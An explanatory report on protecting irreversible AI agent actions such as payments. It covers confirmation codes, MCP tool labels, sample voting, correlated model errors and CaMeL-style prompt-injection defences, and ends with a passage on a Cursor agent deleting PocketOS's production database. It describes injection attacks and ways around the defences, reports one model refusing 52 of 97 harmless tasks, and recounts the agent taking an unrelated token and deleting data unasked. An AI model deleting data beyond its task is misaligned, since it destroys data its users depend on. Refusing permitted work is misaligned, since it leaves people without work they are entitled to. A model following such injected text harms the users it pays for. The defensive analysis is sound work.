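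The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a suitable mechanism, called a handle. In its documentation's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model passes to the next tool. The identifier should be hard to guess and should expire if the server doesn't know who is calling. If the server does know, it should check the caller's authorization on every call, since a handle only identifies the basket and doesn't grant permission to use it.

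According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), handles work well partly because the model can see them and pass them between tools. This is also a weakness when a handle serves as a confirmation, because the model will copy K7QD2M into the second call whether or not the payment is right. The code proves that the receiver accepted a description of the payment, but not that anyone compared the description with the invoice.

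Such a comparison could come from a person, a separate program or a payment mandate that the user signed beforehand. Since July 2026, MCP servers have been able to answer a call by requesting further input. The application shows the request to the user, who can accept, decline or dismiss it. The application then resends the original call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data and the cost of new projects. If the application asks a person, the model doesn't write the answer.

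An agent can make the same payment twice even if each code works only once, because it can prepare the payment again and get a new code. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the receiver also needs a lasting record of what the user approved.

| Addition | Extra tokens | A slip it can expose | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBAN instead of account number | 5 | One wrong digit | A valid account of the wrong payee |
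| Registered name | 9 | An account number changed to a stranger's | A wrong supplier, copied with the matching name |
| Amount in words | 12 | A missing decimal point | A wrong total, copied in both forms |
| Expected balance | 9 | A wrong amount or a repeated call | The wrong payee |
| One-time code and second call | 16 | A stray or altered second call | Wrong details in the first call |

For a payment of £1,250, the added expense, delay and risk of needless rejection are small. The additions total 51 tokens and roughly triple the length of the call. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, they cost about an eighth of a cent. The second call also takes time, and the receiver's reply uses more tokens. If one token in 100,000 were wrong, errors in the additions would cause about one needless rejection in 2,000 payments.

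### Leaving fields out

OpenAI's documentation also suggests the opposite approach of not having the model fill in anything the software already knows. In its example, a customer has already picked an order from a menu, so ordinary code supplies the order number and the refund tool has no parameter for it.

An accounting system that has already recorded and checked the invoice could use the same design. The agent would write only `{"tool": "pay_invoice", "invoice": "20417"}`, and the software would look up the account and the amount. The model could then no longer misplace a decimal point or enter a stranger's account number. The invoice number becomes the critical field, because one wrong digit might select a different unpaid invoice. Adding a check digit to invoice numbers would be an easy way to catch that error. The design also depends on the invoice having been recorded correctly. If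 another language model read the account number from a scanned page, a wrong token there would still reach the payment.

### Labels for dangerous tools

An application needs to know which tools deserve such precautions. MCP lets the author of a tool attach labels for this purpose. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the reference for the current version, defines four labels with true or false values:

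| Label | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, as well as add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true |

The defaults are cautious, so an application should treat an unlabelled tool as dangerous. But none of the labels means "irreversible". A payment adds an entry to a ledger and deletes nothing, so a developer could plausibly set `destructiveHint` to false for a payment tool, or for one that sends emails. Deleting a file that has a backup counts as destructive even though someone can restore the file. The labels also apply to a whole tool, not to individual calls, so a payment of £5 has the same label as one of £5 million.

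A wrong `idempotentHint` could directly cause a double payment, because applications may treat the hint as permission to retry. The bare `pay` tool isn't idempotent, since the receiver can't tell whether two identical calls are an accidental repeat or two intended payments, such as two months' rent. The `commit_payment` tool can be idempotent if the receiver pays only once for each code.

This distinction became more important with the July 2026 version. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the application has to send the call again as a new request with a new number, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. The payment may already have gone through, and the tool can't detect the repeat from the request number because that number changes each time. The tool therefore needs an idempotency key among its own arguments, and the one-time code can serve as that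 key.

The labels are only hints because the server that offers a tool also writes its labels. A malicious server can label a tool as read-only and delete files with it. MCP therefore requires applications to distrust labels unless they trust the server. When the designers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a label it couldn't trust. The designers decided to call every label a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it.

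In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported that people most often used the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. Many servers had no labels, and applications differed in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults. Most applications trusted any server the user had installed. The maintainers advised developers to use controls such as sandboxing and network restrictions for anything that needs a guarantee. For a payment, the corresponding control is a receiver that refuses to pay without a valid code, whatever the tool's label.

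## Voting over repeated samples in a million-step task

The extra fields in a payment call all come from one response, so an early error can affect several of them. Software can instead use voting, which means requesting the same call from the model several times and acting only when enough of the answers match. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get more than a million correct decisions in a row from a small language model.

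### A million moves without an error

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of 20 disks to another peg takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The puzzle makes a good test because the right answer to every step is known, though an ordinary program can solve it easily. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 that tried to write out the whole solution failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account by Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work.

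Meyerson and colleagues instead gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Their system handled a move as follows:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
2. The model writes the next move and the positions that result from it.
3. Software discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
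4. Each remaining response counts as a vote for its exact combination of move and positions.
5. When one answer has three more votes than any other, the software accepts it and puts the new positions into the next prompt.

All 1,048,575 moves were correct. The model's error rate in responses of normal length was on the order of one in a thousand, so without voting it would have made about a thousand wrong moves.

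Three votes per move require at least 3.1 million calls. One of the shortest responses had 256 tokens, which suggests at least 800 million output tokens in total. These would cost $1,600 at an illustrative price of $2 per million, plus input charges. The larger reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but Meyerson and colleagues calculated that GPT-4.1 mini would be far cheaper for the whole task, even with the extra votes.

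### The voting rule

Suppose that only two answers compete, that each sample is right with probability *p*, and that voting continues until one answer leads by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, the right answer could win with the sequence

right, wrong, right, right, right

Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins:

wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong

The first sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p) and the second p(1 − p)⁴, so the first is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely. Every winning sequence has a partner of this kind, and the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. Since one of them must eventually win,

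P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, this is 1/(1 + 999³), or about one in a billion.

The right answer's lead grows by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per vote on average, so a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The following figures are for the whole puzzle with *p* = 0.999:

| Lead required | Error rate per move | Chance of any error in the task | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
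| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | almost certain | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 65% | 2.10 million |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 950 | 3.15 million |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 950,000 | 4.20 million |

Increasing the required lead by one makes errors about a thousand times rarer and adds only a million calls. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four for the same reliability, and about 1,300 times as many calls. A weaker model needs more votes. One that is wrong one time in ten would need a lead of eight, and about ten votes per move, for a 95% chance of finishing the million-step task without an error.

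Voting is cheap here because each vote covers a single move. If every response had to contain 10,000 moves, hardly any would be entirely correct, and the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

The one-in-a-billion figure is a prediction from the formula. A million correct moves show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate after voting was below about 1 in 350,000. Confirming one in a billion would take about three billion moves without an error. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, raised the same problem for life-critical software and argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low.

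### The move that took 18 votes

Most moves needed only three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. In some responses, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the peg, for the top disk and concluded it could put disk 13 there. The top disk was disk 2.

Two of the published responses make this wrong move but record the result differently, with disk 13 at opposite ends of the list. The software required an exact match, so it counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, their votes would have been combined and the vote would have been closer. Both results also broke the rules by leaving a larger disk on a smaller one, so a few lines of code could have rejected them without a vote.

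Meyerson and colleagues looked for such shared errors by counting the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. They expected one or two at most if errors were independent. They found many more when the software accepted long responses and repaired malformed ones, and fewer when it discarded both. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2 and kept reconsidering the same options until it reached the length limit. A formatting error can also indicate faulty reasoning, which is another reason not to repair a malformed tool call.

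Before the full run, the researchers also tried the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. This rules out a large overlap between the two runs' errors, but not a small one. At one error in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors. If a tenth of them had a cause shared by both runs, the chance of seeing no overlap would still be about one in three.

### When the model favours the wrong answer

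Voting makes the most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. Suppose an agent reads ordinary invoices correctly in 99.9% of samples, but one invoice in 10,000 has a misleading layout. On those invoices, 40% of samples give the right total and 60% give the same wrong total.

| Rule | Ordinary invoices paid wrongly | Misleading invoices paid wrongly | All invoices paid wrongly |
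|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | about 1 in 940 |
| Vote with a lead of 3 | 1 in a billion | 77% | about 1 in 13,000 |
| Vote with a lead of 10 | practically none | 98% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Three identical answers, or no payment | 1 in a billion | 22% | about 1 in 46,000 |

Requiring a lead of three votes removes almost all the random slips. Misleading invoices then cause nearly all the remaining wrong payments. Raising the required lead to ten makes the overall result slightly worse.

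The last rule does better because it can hold a payment when the three samples disagree. The puzzle solver had to choose a move to continue, but a payment can usually wait for someone to review it. The rule would hold about one ordinary payment in 330. It fails when a large majority of samples give the same wrong answer. If 95% of samples gave the same wrong total, all three would agree on it 86% of the time.

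*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that models often concentrate on a single wrong answer, with correlations between samples of 0.53 to 0.97. If the correlation is ρ, then *N* votes are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine samples are therefore worth 1.7 independent votes at the lower end of the range and barely more than one at the upper end.

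*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting for business agents, assumes that samples are independent because each has a different random seed. Different seeds make the draws independent, but every draw uses the same probabilities. If those probabilities favour a wrong answer, most of the samples will give it.

Voting on tool calls also requires a rule for when two calls match. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding emails and scheduling meetings, and ran each task ten times. The models usually called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments they passed to the tools were less consistent, at 0.69, but the differences did not predict failure and were often harmless, such as a reworded search query. An exact-match vote would count such calls as different. For a payment,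 the software could compare the account, amount and currency and ignore the wording of the reference. Arguments varied most when the request was ambiguous, so a split vote may also mean that the agent should ask the user to clarify.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Long before language models existed, engineers hoped that different authors would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and software takes the majority result. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project.

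In a million tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two tests. Some programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They tested whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

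A failure meant an error in any of 241 results, most of them intermediate, so these figures are not counts of wrong launches. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Knight and Leveson did not reject voting altogether in the original paper, but concluded that a system of several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

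In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They had 23 models write the same program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Changing the model or the programming language did not eliminate these shared failures. Where the task required the smallest circle containing three points, many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

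Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues calculated this from how often the majority was wrong in every possible group. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures made up more than half the total. The remaining failures fit a pattern in which two of the three programs had the same fault and the group failed about 419 tests, roughly as many as either of those two alone.

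### Different models, same answer

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the only options are "approve" and "reject", there is just one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

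This measure doesn't show how often every model is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured that directly for 67 models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Voting could not have solved those problems, because none of the answers was right. Some of the 17 may reflect faulty grading, since an error in the answer key would make every model appear wrong. Despite the shared failures, a mixture of models did better than repeated samples from one model of similar quality.

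Adding more models can help less than expected for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but majority voting did not always select the correct answer. These questions were difficult, and models should share fewer errors when copying an amount from a clear invoice.

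### Errors in the model's own text

Asking the model to check its answer is cheaper than voting, but a model may overlook an error because it appears in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors in two places. In one condition, the error was at the end of the user's message. In the other, it was in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

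1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot over 14 open models was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show an author correcting a mistake. The 14 models were not reasoning models, whose training examples contain many more corrections, so current agents may do better.

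Moving the text to a user's message does not solve the problem. When Tsui presented models' natural errors to them this way, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors. Planted errors are often easy to recognize, but a model lacks the knowledge to detect many of its natural errors.

### Same prompt, fresh context or another model

An agent usually reads documents and tool results before taking an irreversible action, and any false information in them can influence every vote sampled afterward. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which an agent working with images had the right answer before a tool returned a wrong result. In 43 of them, the agent then changed its answer to a wrong one.

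Voting among different models can also add little accuracy when they rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how real-world questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. The vote was right only 82.9% of the time, apparently because the models often relied on the same ambiguous or misleading search results.

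The context can make an agent repeat itself even after an explicit failure. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, working one step at a time, repeated a tool call with identical arguments in 30% to 45% of tasks. It often did so after the first call had failed or returned nothing. Two identical calls in the same conversation are therefore weak evidence that the call is right.

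| Source of the second answer | What it can catch | What it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, new sample | An unlucky draw | Everything in the prompt, and any wrong answer the model favours |
| Same model, fresh context | Also an error from earlier in the conversation | The model's habitual misreadings, and anything false in the original documents |
| Different model, fresh context | Also some habitual misreadings, and a serving fault that persists at one provider | Mistakes common to many models, and anything false in the original documents |

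Drawing a new sample from the same prompt takes the least compute. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that an unusual phrase does not mislead every vote, although they did not need this for the puzzle. Using a fresh context takes more compute because the model has to read the invoice again. The model also needs to start from the invoice itself, because if it receives the first agent's summary, it may confirm a wrong amount in the summary.

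Using a different model requires a second provider and will hold up some payments when the two models disagree for harmless reasons. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for an irreversible payment, provided that both models read the invoice separately and a disagreement stops the payment. The supplier register is still needed, because neither a second model nor a human approver can recognize a fraudster's account number from the invoice alone.

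## Injected text and the CaMeL design

Extra fields and repeated samples catch errors that are unlikely to match across fields or samples. Injected text gets past these checks because its author can make all the values match. A forged invoice can pair the attacker's IBAN with the name registered to that account. An attacker who knows the schema can also ask for every field in it, and a model that accepts the invoice will fill them in.

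This corresponds to a shared fraction *β* of 1 in the earlier calculation. The supplier register is the only check on the payment call that would still stop the payment.

Using a different model for the second check may not help either. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The strongest defence used one model to check the page's code and another to check the screenshot, with settings so cautious that they caused many false alarms. An attack that altered an image's pixels still got past it.

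Attackers can also keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

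### Text that software mistakes for structure

Some injected text imitates the formatting that an agent's software uses, such as the marker that opens a user's turn or a complete tool call. The software may then treat the imitation as a real marker or tool call, regardless of the surrounding text.

A model receives its instructions, the user's messages and the tool results as a single stream of tokens, with markers separating them. Each marker is normally a single reserved token. If an email contains the same characters as a marker, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can encode them as the reserved token or as several ordinary ones, and the logs look identical in both cases.

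Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested the effect of this choice by giving four families of open-weight models the same poisoned tool results in both encodings, controlling for the extra tokens that the ordinary encoding needs. On three families, ordinary tokens reduced the attacks' success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B the reduction was only 8 points, because the model still recognized the imitated marker from its text while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the reduction grew to 50 points.

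The remedy is to encode all outside text as ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option for this, but it covers only the markers a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the site, which use 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option does not cover markers used for tool results, where an agent reads most untrusted text.

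A similar confusion could occur in the model's output. An agent summarizing an email may quote a line that looks like a tool call, and a parser that searches for that pattern could run the line. If every call must begin with a reserved token, and the parser checks for that token's ID instead of its characters, the parser will treat a line quoted in ordinary tokens as text.

Escaping gives similar protection within a call by writing special characters so that they have no special effect. If a supplier's name contains a quotation mark, a JSON library puts a backslash before it, so the name can't end its field early and start another. The escaping has to suit the format. HTML escaping replaces angle brackets but leaves square brackets alone, so it breaks only some models' markers. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that whether escaping breaks a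 marker depends only on the escaping rules and the marker's characters, so developers can check it without running a model.

These measures are cheap and worth having. They do nothing about an email that asks in plain words for payment to a new account.

### A payment under CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called CaMeL. It limits what a model can do if it follows injected instructions, rather than trying to stop the model from following them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a version of Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

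Suppose that a user writes, "Pay the invoice that Harrow Paper emailed yesterday." In simplified form, CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools. It never sees the email.
2. From these alone, it writes a short program, shown below.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
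4. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an IBAN and an amount. It has no tools.
5. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may receive it. Anything computed from the value inherits the record.
6. Before the payment, a policy checks the records. It might require the IBAN to come from the user or the supplier register.

```
email   = find_email(sender="Harrow Paper", about="invoice")
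invoice = quarantined_model(email, "extract IBAN and amount")
pay(iban=invoice.iban, amount=invoice.amount)
```

If the email also contains a request to forward the company's bank statements, nothing happens, because no line of the program forwards anything. This separation stops many attacks without any policy. AgentDojo's banking section combines 16 tasks with 9 attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that 97 of the 144 combinations needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task.

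In the other 47, the program could already contain the calls that the attack needed. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice with an attacker's account number, where the sequence of actions is right but the money goes to the wrong place. The policy in step 6 would stop that payment because the IBAN came from an email, but it would also stop payment of an honest invoice, whose IBAN has the same record.

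### The cost in tasks and tokens

AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings, and 949 test cases that pair a task with a planted instruction. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare GPT-4o with and without CaMeL. They took the figures for CaMeL from its developers' published results, which they could not fully reproduce.

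| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL lowers the task completion rate by 29 percentage points when there is no attack, but does not lower it under attack. It also uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a task that would otherwise use 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens would cost 21 cents with CaMeL instead of 7.5. For most companies, the drop in completed tasks would matter more than the added cost.

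In later tests with other models and settings, CaMeL completed even fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own competing system completed 59.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models, switching its policies on and off. Without policies, the models completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs, and a few attacks succeeded. With policies, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but each model completed only 18 of 48. Checking where values came from therefore stopped CaMeL from completing nearly half of the banking tasks it could otherwise do.

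CaMeL's other drawback is that it has to write the program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a document requires one, whereas CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on industrial maintenance tasks with no policies in force. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to plan better, but they may not make the policies less restrictive, since a rule against paying an IBAN found in an email applies to every model.

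The zero in the last column of the table is less informative than it looks, because AgentDojo's attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0% with a simple filter, a model that deletes suspicious instructions from tool results, and their agent completed 74.1% of the harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several cooperating agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, though they caution that stronger attacks might succeed. The benchmark can also distort the count of completed tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

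The better argument for CaMeL is that its interpreter runs only the program, so it doesn't need to recognize an injected instruction to forward bank statements, whereas a filter has to recognize each attack, including ones nobody has tried yet.

### Ways around the separation

That argument holds only if outside text never reaches the program. Garby and colleagues found a case where it effectively did. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With policies off, an injected instruction could then trigger any tool.

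They also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of secret data. First, the interpreter marks a variable as secret if the program changes it under a secret condition, but not if the condition causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the condition. The second leak comes from the loop outside the interpreter that reruns a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the data, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues built a language with a machine-checked proof that secrets cannot reach public outputs in these ways.

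When one agent passes outside text to another, the receiving agent can treat that text as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent its own CaMeL and had a coordinating agent send a summary of database records to a messaging agent. The summary contained an injected instruction and arrived as part of the messaging agent's request, so that agent's privileged model read the instruction and added an email to the attacker. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On average across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without a defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

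Users can also expose the privileged model to injected text directly, by pasting an email that contains it into their request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists the design's trust in the initial prompt as one of its three gaps.

### Checking each argument separately

Several successors try to recover the lost tasks with finer checks. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT, which gives every argument of a tool a role. A "target", such as a recipient or an account number, must come from a trusted source, while "content" may come from anywhere. A web page may therefore supply the body of an email but not its recipient. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both and the lower of their trust levels.

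On the three strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested, neither CaMeL nor PACT let any AgentDojo attack succeed, and PACT completed more of the harmless tasks:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

Some of the gain may reflect how Fan and colleagues set up CaMeL. They describe it as judging each call as a whole, but according to Girrens and Wang, its policies can already require a trusted source for a single argument. PACT also has to assign roles and sources automatically, and on 20 real tools it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources right. A company with only a few irreversible tools could assign the roles by hand.

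Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It also keeps the records on stored data, so an invoice saved on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks to pay it on Tuesday. With a small model, switching on these checks cut successful attacks from four in 949 to none, but it also cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

Another approach is to delay the irreversible part. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes local changes in a copy and holds outgoing actions in a queue until software has checked the whole task. In the paper's test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful effect, while adapters that imitated existing defences stopped 14.

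A trusted source can still supply the wrong payee. For example, the user might ask to pay Harrow Paper, and the agent might take Harrow Print's account number from the supplier register. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 substitutions of this kind, such as the legal team's address in place of the manager's. A check on sources alone let all 50 through. A check modelled on CaMeL required each value to appear word for word in the user's request. It blocked all 50 substitutions, but it also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks in which the user had written something like "my manager".

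Their own system, IntentFlow, looks up such phrases in a directory and compares the result with the agent's proposed value. It blocked all 50 substitutions and allowed all 50 harmless tasks. But the benchmark supplied the user's intent, so the result doesn't show how well software can infer intent from a request.

### When the payee has to come from the email

A new supplier's account number may appear only on its first invoice. A rule based only on where the number came from must either block honest suppliers or accept fraudulent ones.

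Garby and colleagues' agent lets the model declare a particular untrusted value acceptable while it is writing the program, before it has seen any outside data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding these exceptions would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing the task when the file was genuine. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and placed it outside what their system defends against.

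Someone therefore has to confirm the account number through a channel that the injected text can't reach. An employee could phone the supplier on the number in the signed contract, since a fraudulent invoice would list the fraudster's own number. The employee should also read the IBAN from the stored payment rather than from a message written by the agent, which injected text could have shaped. *Causality Laundering* (2026) similarly requires software that upgrades a value's trust to be outside the model's control, and it suggests limiting each upgrade to specific values. CapLease likewise ties a user's confirmation to one exact action.

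Asking the user to click "approve" is weaker, because the IBAN on the screen will match the one on a forged invoice. In one test by Ameur and colleagues, referring unclear destinations to the user raised the number of harmless tasks completed from 14 to 28 out of 30, but they assumed the user always answers correctly.

To avoid the expense of phoning about every invoice, a company can store each confirmed IBAN in its supplier register. If it receives 5,000 invoices a year from 200 suppliers, and 20 of them change banks, it needs at most 220 calls, one for each supplier and one for each change. Later payments pass the policy because the IBAN comes from the register. The agent must not be able to edit the register, because injected text could make it add the attacker's account before requesting a payment.

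## The deletion of PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. There was no injected text, and the agent's command was well formed.

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder posted on X the next day, describes these steps:

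1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an API token, a string that software sends in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request containing the token and the volume's identifier.
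5. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but Crane's customers, the rental firms, had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

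*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, which is roughly how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post. By then PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup, but all newer data was still missing. Railway restored the missing data on Sunday or Monday (reports differ). *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this happened within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive contacting Crane.

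### Three accounts of the cause

Railway published its own account on the following Tuesday, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had also asked the agent to explain itself and included its answer in his post. The three accounts agree on the request but differ on what went wrong:

| | Crane | Railway | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
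| The token | He had created it to manage web domains, and nothing warned him that it could delete data | It had access to the whole account, the broadest type available | No comment |
| The missing safeguard | The API should have demanded confirmation | The dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but this older API call did not | It should have asked first |
| The backups | Railway stored them in the same volume, so they were gone too | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups offsite | No comment |
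| The agent's mistake | It ignored its safety rules | It took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging |

The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy had survived, although neither Abdelwahab nor the chief executive said which copy Railway used. Crane had reason to think no copy had survived. He quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and more than a day after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

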